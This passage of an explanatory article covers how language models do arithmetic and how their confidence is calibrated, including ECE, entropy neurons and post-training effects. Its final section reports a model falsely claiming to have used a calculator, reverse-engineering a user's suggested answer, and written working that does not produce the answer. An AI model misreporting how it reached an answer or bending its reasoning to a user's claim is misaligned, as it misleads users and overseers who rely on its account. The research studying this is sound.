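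The two-path method that Claude uses for 36 + 59 would also fail on a long product. A rough size and an exact last digit are enough to determine a two-digit answer. For 592 × 392, however, an estimate with a standard deviation of 5 per cent leaves about 23,200 numbers within one standard deviation of the true product, and about 2,320 of them end in 4. To pick out 232,064, the estimate would have to be accurate to within 5 units, or about 0.002 per cent. A model with only these two paths could write the first and last digits correctly, but would have to guess most of the digits in between.

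Multiplication appears harder for these models even when the answer is short. Llama3-8B got 84 per cent of products below 1,000 right, compared with 97 per cent of sums. Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads to account for most of its performance on multiplication, but only 6 for each of the other operations. They also found neurons with partial rules for these products, so such rules are not unique to addition. It is unknown whether models combine them to produce the digits of a long product. Bai and colleagues give the most detailed account of longer products, but their small network learned to multiply four-digit numbers only through special training.

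The digits that are hardest to get right can differ between models and tasks. When Gemma made a mistake in a three-digit sum, the first digit was almost always wrong and the last was usually right. Llama 2 and Mistral showed the opposite pattern on long products, so we can't assume that an explanation of Gemma's errors also applies to them.

An intervention could directly test whether a model computes the last digit of a long product. Given the prompt "592\*392=23206", a model that multiplies the units digits should favour 4. A researcher could also run the model on 593 × 392, then replace the hidden state for the final 2 of 592 with the one for the 3 of 593. The units digits would then be 3 and 2, so the probability should move from 4 to 6. If it didn't move, either the model doesn't use that digit or it had already copied the digit elsewhere before the replacement. Repeating the replacement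 after each layer would distinguish these possibilities, because replacing a digit that the model uses must have an effect if it is done early enough.

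## What confidence tracks across many questions, and after written working

Interventions require access to a model's weights and a lot of work on each prompt. Measuring calibration requires only questions with known answers and the model's confidence in each of its answers, so researchers have done it much more widely. Most of their results concern general knowledge and word problems, not bare multiplication, but they show how much a model's confidence can depend on things other than the computation.

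### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, taken over all bins b

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The table gives a worked example with 100 invented answers.

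| Answers in bin | Average confidence (per cent) | Number right | Accuracy (per cent) | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 44 | 88 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 75 | 21 | 70 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 45 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 1.0 |

The ECE is 6 per cent. The model is underconfident in the bottom bin and overconfident in the other two, but these errors don't cancel because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

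A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.75 and got 75 per cent of them right would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for this model and 1 for a model whose confidence separates the two groups perfectly.

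### Four calibrated ways to get a first digit

An estimator and an exact calculator can both be perfectly calibrated. The table compares four processes that predict the first digit of a product of two long random numbers, assuming that each one's confidence matches how often it is right in a given situation.

| Process | Average confidence in its digit (per cent) | Digits right (per cent) | ECE (per cent) |
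|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 1 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Estimating with a 5 per cent error | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Long multiplication with occasional slips | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Exact long multiplication | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The two processes in the middle have the same accuracy, average confidence and ECE, but their confidence varies differently between problems. The estimator's confidence depends on how far its estimate is from a digit boundary. The confidence of long multiplication is 0.84 on every problem if its slips occur at random.

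Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration always refers to a particular set of questions. A different test set can therefore distinguish the estimator from long multiplication. Suppose every product lies just above or just below 200,000. The estimate then falls on the right side only half the time, but the estimator is still confident whenever its estimate is some distance from 200,000, because its confidence doesn't account for how close the true products are to that boundary. Its confidence averages 75 per cent and its accuracy is 50 per cent, so its ECE rises from 0 to 25 per cent. Both kinds of long multiplication stay calibrated, so calibration that collapses near digit boundaries suggests an estimate.

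### Calibration before and after post-training

Much of the work on language models' calibration goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested models on multiple-choice questions and on their own judgements. In one format, the researchers gave a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. A 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this task.

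The same researchers found poor calibration after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less well calibrated after post-training.

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the damage by adjusting the temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

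pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

They used a temperature of 2.5. With the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, this lowers the top token's probability from 0.84 to 0.57. The tokens' order stays the same, so a model that always writes its most probable token gives the same answers as before. Calibration can therefore go from poor to good with no change in how the model works out an answer.

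Nakkiran and colleagues explain why models are often calibrated without any training for it. Suppose that on a large group of questions a model gives its answer a probability of 0.7 and an alternative 0.3, but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Its average training loss on these questions is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 would lower the loss to 0.673. The researchers argue that training on text already makes such easy improvements. When an answer is several tokens long, the model can make this correction only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each possible answer, though it doesn't have to identify the correct one.

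They proved parts of this argument and tested its predictions on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, they sampled several responses, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the measure of confidence. Models without post-training were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models and models that reasoned in writing first were not.

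This kind of calibration is unlikely for long products. The argument for it assumes that training has corrected the model's confidence on the kind of question being tested. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible if such questions make up a reasonable share of the training text, but products of five-digit numbers are too rare in it.

Later studies conflict on whether post-training makes a model's confidence less reliable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an ECE of 21.2 per cent for GPT-4o and reduced it to 7.0 per cent by using a small model without post-training as a reference. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the versions without post-training, at every size tested. The effect probably depends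 on the training method and how researchers measure confidence, so there is no general rule for correcting the probabilities of a post-trained model.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which change a model's confidence while hardly affecting its answer. These neurons are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, but they write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero, so they add almost nothing directly to any token's logit.

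Entropy neurons act through layer normalization, which divides the hidden state by its own spread just before the final matrix. An entropy neuron increases the spread, so the division shrinks the rest of the hidden state and therefore all the logits. If the neuron doubles the spread, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top token's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature of 2 would have the same effect, but the model applies this change itself and can do so for only some predictions.

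To test this explanation, the researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then did the same while preventing the normalization from responding. The two measurements were about equal for ordinary neurons, but for entropy neurons the second was substantially smaller, in some cases less than half the first.

Llama 2-7B, one of the three models in the multiplication study, has such neurons. A low token probability on a digit could therefore mean that the model has weak grounds for the digit, or that it has stronger grounds but these neurons have lowered its confidence. Gambardella and colleagues' Monte Carlo figures should be less affected, because they depend only on which token ranks highest, which doesn't change when all the logits shrink equally.

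Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. This moves the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies, which models tend to fall back on when they are very uncertain. The shift could change an answer. For example, if a model gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4, and "1" is 1.67 times as common as "2", adding the full logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit would make "1" slightly more probable. The answer's first digit would then reflect both a computation and a guess based on token frequency. The researchers studied ordinary text, and did not test whether the neurons do this in arithmetic.

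Both kinds of neuron make sense as protection against confident mistakes. Neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong. In repeated text, where a model can predict the next token by copying, entropy neurons reduce its confidence that the repetition will continue.

### Equal probabilities with different causes

For some questions, a model should be uncertain even though any answer it might give is acceptable. *Certain but not Probable?* tested GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten such tasks, including flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a card. GPT-4.1 assigned "heads" a probability of almost exactly 1, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. For a six-sided die, it assigned "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair, instead of the correct 0.17. Both models could state the right probabilities in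 conversation.

A probability near 1 on "heads" looks just like a probability near 1 on the digit "4" after "2 × 2 =", but for the coin it reflects only a fixed preference about which valid word to write. The DeepSeek figures are harder to interpret because the model answered "4" in all ten die rolls, although its average probabilities for that answer were only 0.30 and 0.59 in the two versions of the prompt. If those probabilities were accurate, ten fours in a row would occur at most about once in 5,600 attempts.

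A probability can also be correct and still not show how much evidence supports it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Someone who starts with no view about a coin and then sees k heads in n tosses should predict heads with probability

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After one head in two tosses, or 20 heads in 40, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5. If the next toss is a head, the prediction rises to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. The probability alone doesn't distinguish a weakly supported prediction from a well-supported one, but how much it changes with new evidence does.

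Li and colleagues gave models the same evidence either as a written record of 64 coin tosses or as a summary count of heads and tails. They selected cases in which the two forms led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models compared, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far. In the sixth, the two estimates moved by similar amounts.

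When models wrote down the totals before answering, the difference almost disappeared, and the 64 tosses influenced the estimate about as much as they should. The models used the written total even when they had miscounted. Li and colleagues conclude that the models reconstruct how much evidence they have from the text each time instead of keeping track of it.

Different models can also arrive at similar probabilities in different ways. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, two small older models, on the last words of about 3,000 unfinished sentences. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. When the researchers converted the hidden states after each layer into probabilities, Pythia's predictions strengthened gradually, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the last layer. Part of this difference may come from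 how each model encodes words in its earlier layers, so the contrast is only moderate evidence that the underlying processes differ.

### Confidence after written working

When a model writes out its working, the final answer often just repeats a number that is already in the text. Suppose a model writes

592 × 392 = 592 × 400 − 592 × 8 = 236,800 − 4,736 = 232,064

and then "The answer is". The next token will be "2" with a probability close to 1, because the model only has to copy it. If the model had made a mistake in the subtraction and written 232,164, it would copy that number just as confidently. As with the correct earlier digits supplied in the multiplication study, the text before the token has changed the task.

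The probability that the model answers correctly is an average over all the working it might write, just as confidence in free generation is an average over prefixes. If the working leads to the right number 70 per cent of the time and the model copies the result with a probability of 0.99, it answers correctly about 69 per cent of the time. But the final token of any one response still has a probability of 0.99. Estimating the 69 per cent requires sampling many responses and counting the correct answers.

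Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematical word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, which uses larger numbers. The models wrote their reasoning and then a final number. The researchers compared several measures of confidence, including the average probability of the answer tokens and the average over the whole response. The table gives the ECE on GSMHard, in per cent.

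| Model | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole response | Asking "True or False?" | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0 | 62.2 | 45.7 | 33.3 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.8 | 72.5 | 63.6 | 25.1 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 32.0 | 63.7 | 58.8 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 81.0 | 19.0 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70.1 | 29.8 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 18.8 |

For both Qwen models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer tokens is almost exactly the share of wrong answers. The largest gap in any single bin is also nearly equal to the ECE, as happens when all the answers fall into one bin. The models must therefore have given their answer tokens an average probability of about 1.00. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got three in ten of these problems wrong, but gave its final number a probability close to 1 each time.

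The average over the whole response was better calibrated than the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, it lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B-Thinking from 4.2 to 0.6 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to small differences in probability that accumulate over the working. In Llama-3.1-8B's responses to GSM8K, the running average gradually rose before correct final answers and fell before wrong ones.

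Some of this good calibration is probably a coincidence. Llama-3.2-3B's average token probability was about 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.89 on SVAMP and 0.89 on GSMHard, while its accuracy was 78, 82 and 26 per cent. The model was overconfident on all three datasets, but its average probability was close to its accuracy on the two easier ones and far from it on GSMHard. The average contains some information about which answers are right within a dataset, but it hardly changes between datasets of very different difficulty.

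Averaging also hides individual low-probability steps. If 99 tokens in a 100-token response have a probability of 0.99 and one digit in the working has a probability of 0.20, the average is still 0.98. The geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low values, is 0.97. On GSMHard, the geometric mean had a lower ECE than the ordinary average for all five models, which suggests that improbable steps indicate errors. So an obvious place to look for a problem's difficulty is the token where the model does the hard arithmetic, such as the first digit of 4,736.

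### Recalibration and dropout

A low ECE after recalibration can be misleading. Ma and colleagues used labelled examples to estimate the accuracy at each level of confidence, then replaced the confidence with that accuracy. For the answer tokens of Qwen3-8B-Thinking on GSMHard, this reduced the ECE from 19.0 to 3.4 per cent. But nearly all these tokens had a probability of about 1, so the correction can have done little more than replace 1 with the model's average accuracy, which doesn't distinguish one problem from another.

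The effect of such corrections also depends on the questions. A correction learned on GSM8K lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on GSMHard by 21 points, but one learned on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 19 points.

Ma and colleagues kept the written response fixed, switched on dropout and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens changed between runs. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every model on GSMHard. Individual runs usually stayed confident, but their results differed. So a token can have a probability near 1 in an ordinary run and still be sensitive to small disturbances in the network.

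However, the researchers had to choose a dropout rate for each model and dataset, using 100 problems with known answers. On those from GSM8K, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B was 15.9 per cent at a rate of 0.10 and 57.6 per cent at 0.20. Gambardella and colleagues used a rate of 0.10 throughout and measured confidence differently, so these figures don't apply directly to their results. Still, their confidence values could well have been much higher or lower at a different rate. Their comparison of first and last digits at the same rate is more reliable than the confidence values themselves.

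### Working that the model did not do

Written working can also describe a calculation that never took place. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work out 5 × cos(23423), rounded down. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a value for the cosine, but the graph of its internal features showed no sign that it had calculated one. The answer was wrong, and the researchers' best explanation is that the model guessed.

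In another version, the prompt added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. This time the graph showed the model working backwards from the user's 4. It was about to multiply by 5, so it chose 0.8 as the cosine. With the angle in radians, the cosine is 0.755, which gives 3 after multiplying and rounding down. Once the model has written "5 × 0.8 =", the text fully justifies a high probability on "4". That probability would be equally high whether the 0.8 came from a real calculation, a guess or the user's suggestion.

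These are single examples, and few people would expect a model to compute the cosine of 23,423 without written working. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a calculation that models can do. They had three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 47 × 68, the partial products are 47 × 8 = 376 and 47 × 60 = 2820, and their sum is 3196.

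To test whether a model uses its written working, the researchers changed one partial product by up to 9 and let the model continue. If 376 becomes 379, a model that adds the written numbers should answer 3199, while one that gets the product directly from the question should still answer 3196. They used the results to train a probe that predicts, from the hidden state just before the sum, whether the model is following its working. The table shows the percentage of new problems the probe assigned to each class. Working is "consistent" if the two partial products add up to the model's answer.

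| Model | Follows working, consistent | Follows working, inconsistent | Doesn't follow, consistent | Doesn't follow, inconsistent | Products right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2 | 26.2 | 7.9 | 53.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 10.2 | 76.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.4 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 62.9 |

In nearly a quarter of Qwen's responses, the working was correct but the answer apparently didn't come from it. Someone reading such a response would have no reason to doubt that the model had used the working.

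Hong and colleagues interpret these cases as recall of the product from memory. This is plausible for two-digit numbers, but their test can't establish it. The test counts a model as following its working only if the new sum is exactly right, so a model that uses the altered number but adds incorrectly counts as not following. A model might also detect that 379 is wrong and correct it. The probe agreed with the test results in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

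The researchers did not report token probabilities, but measuring them after the same change would show what the final digits depend on. Both 3196 and 3199 begin with 319, so a high probability on the first three digits is compatible with either source, and only the last digit distinguishes the two. If the probability moves from 6 to 9 after the change, the model is relying on the written numbers.

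Models can learn to rely more on their working. Hong and colleagues trained the models further, rewarding correct answers and agreement between the written working and the probe's result. With the most effective method for each model, accuracy rose from 76.3 to 84.7 per cent for Qwen and from 62.9 to 78.8 per cent for Gemma. On problems where the probe and the working came to agree after training, changing a partial product altered the output 72 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent before training. The researchers selected these problems because they had improved, and the change across all problems was smaller.
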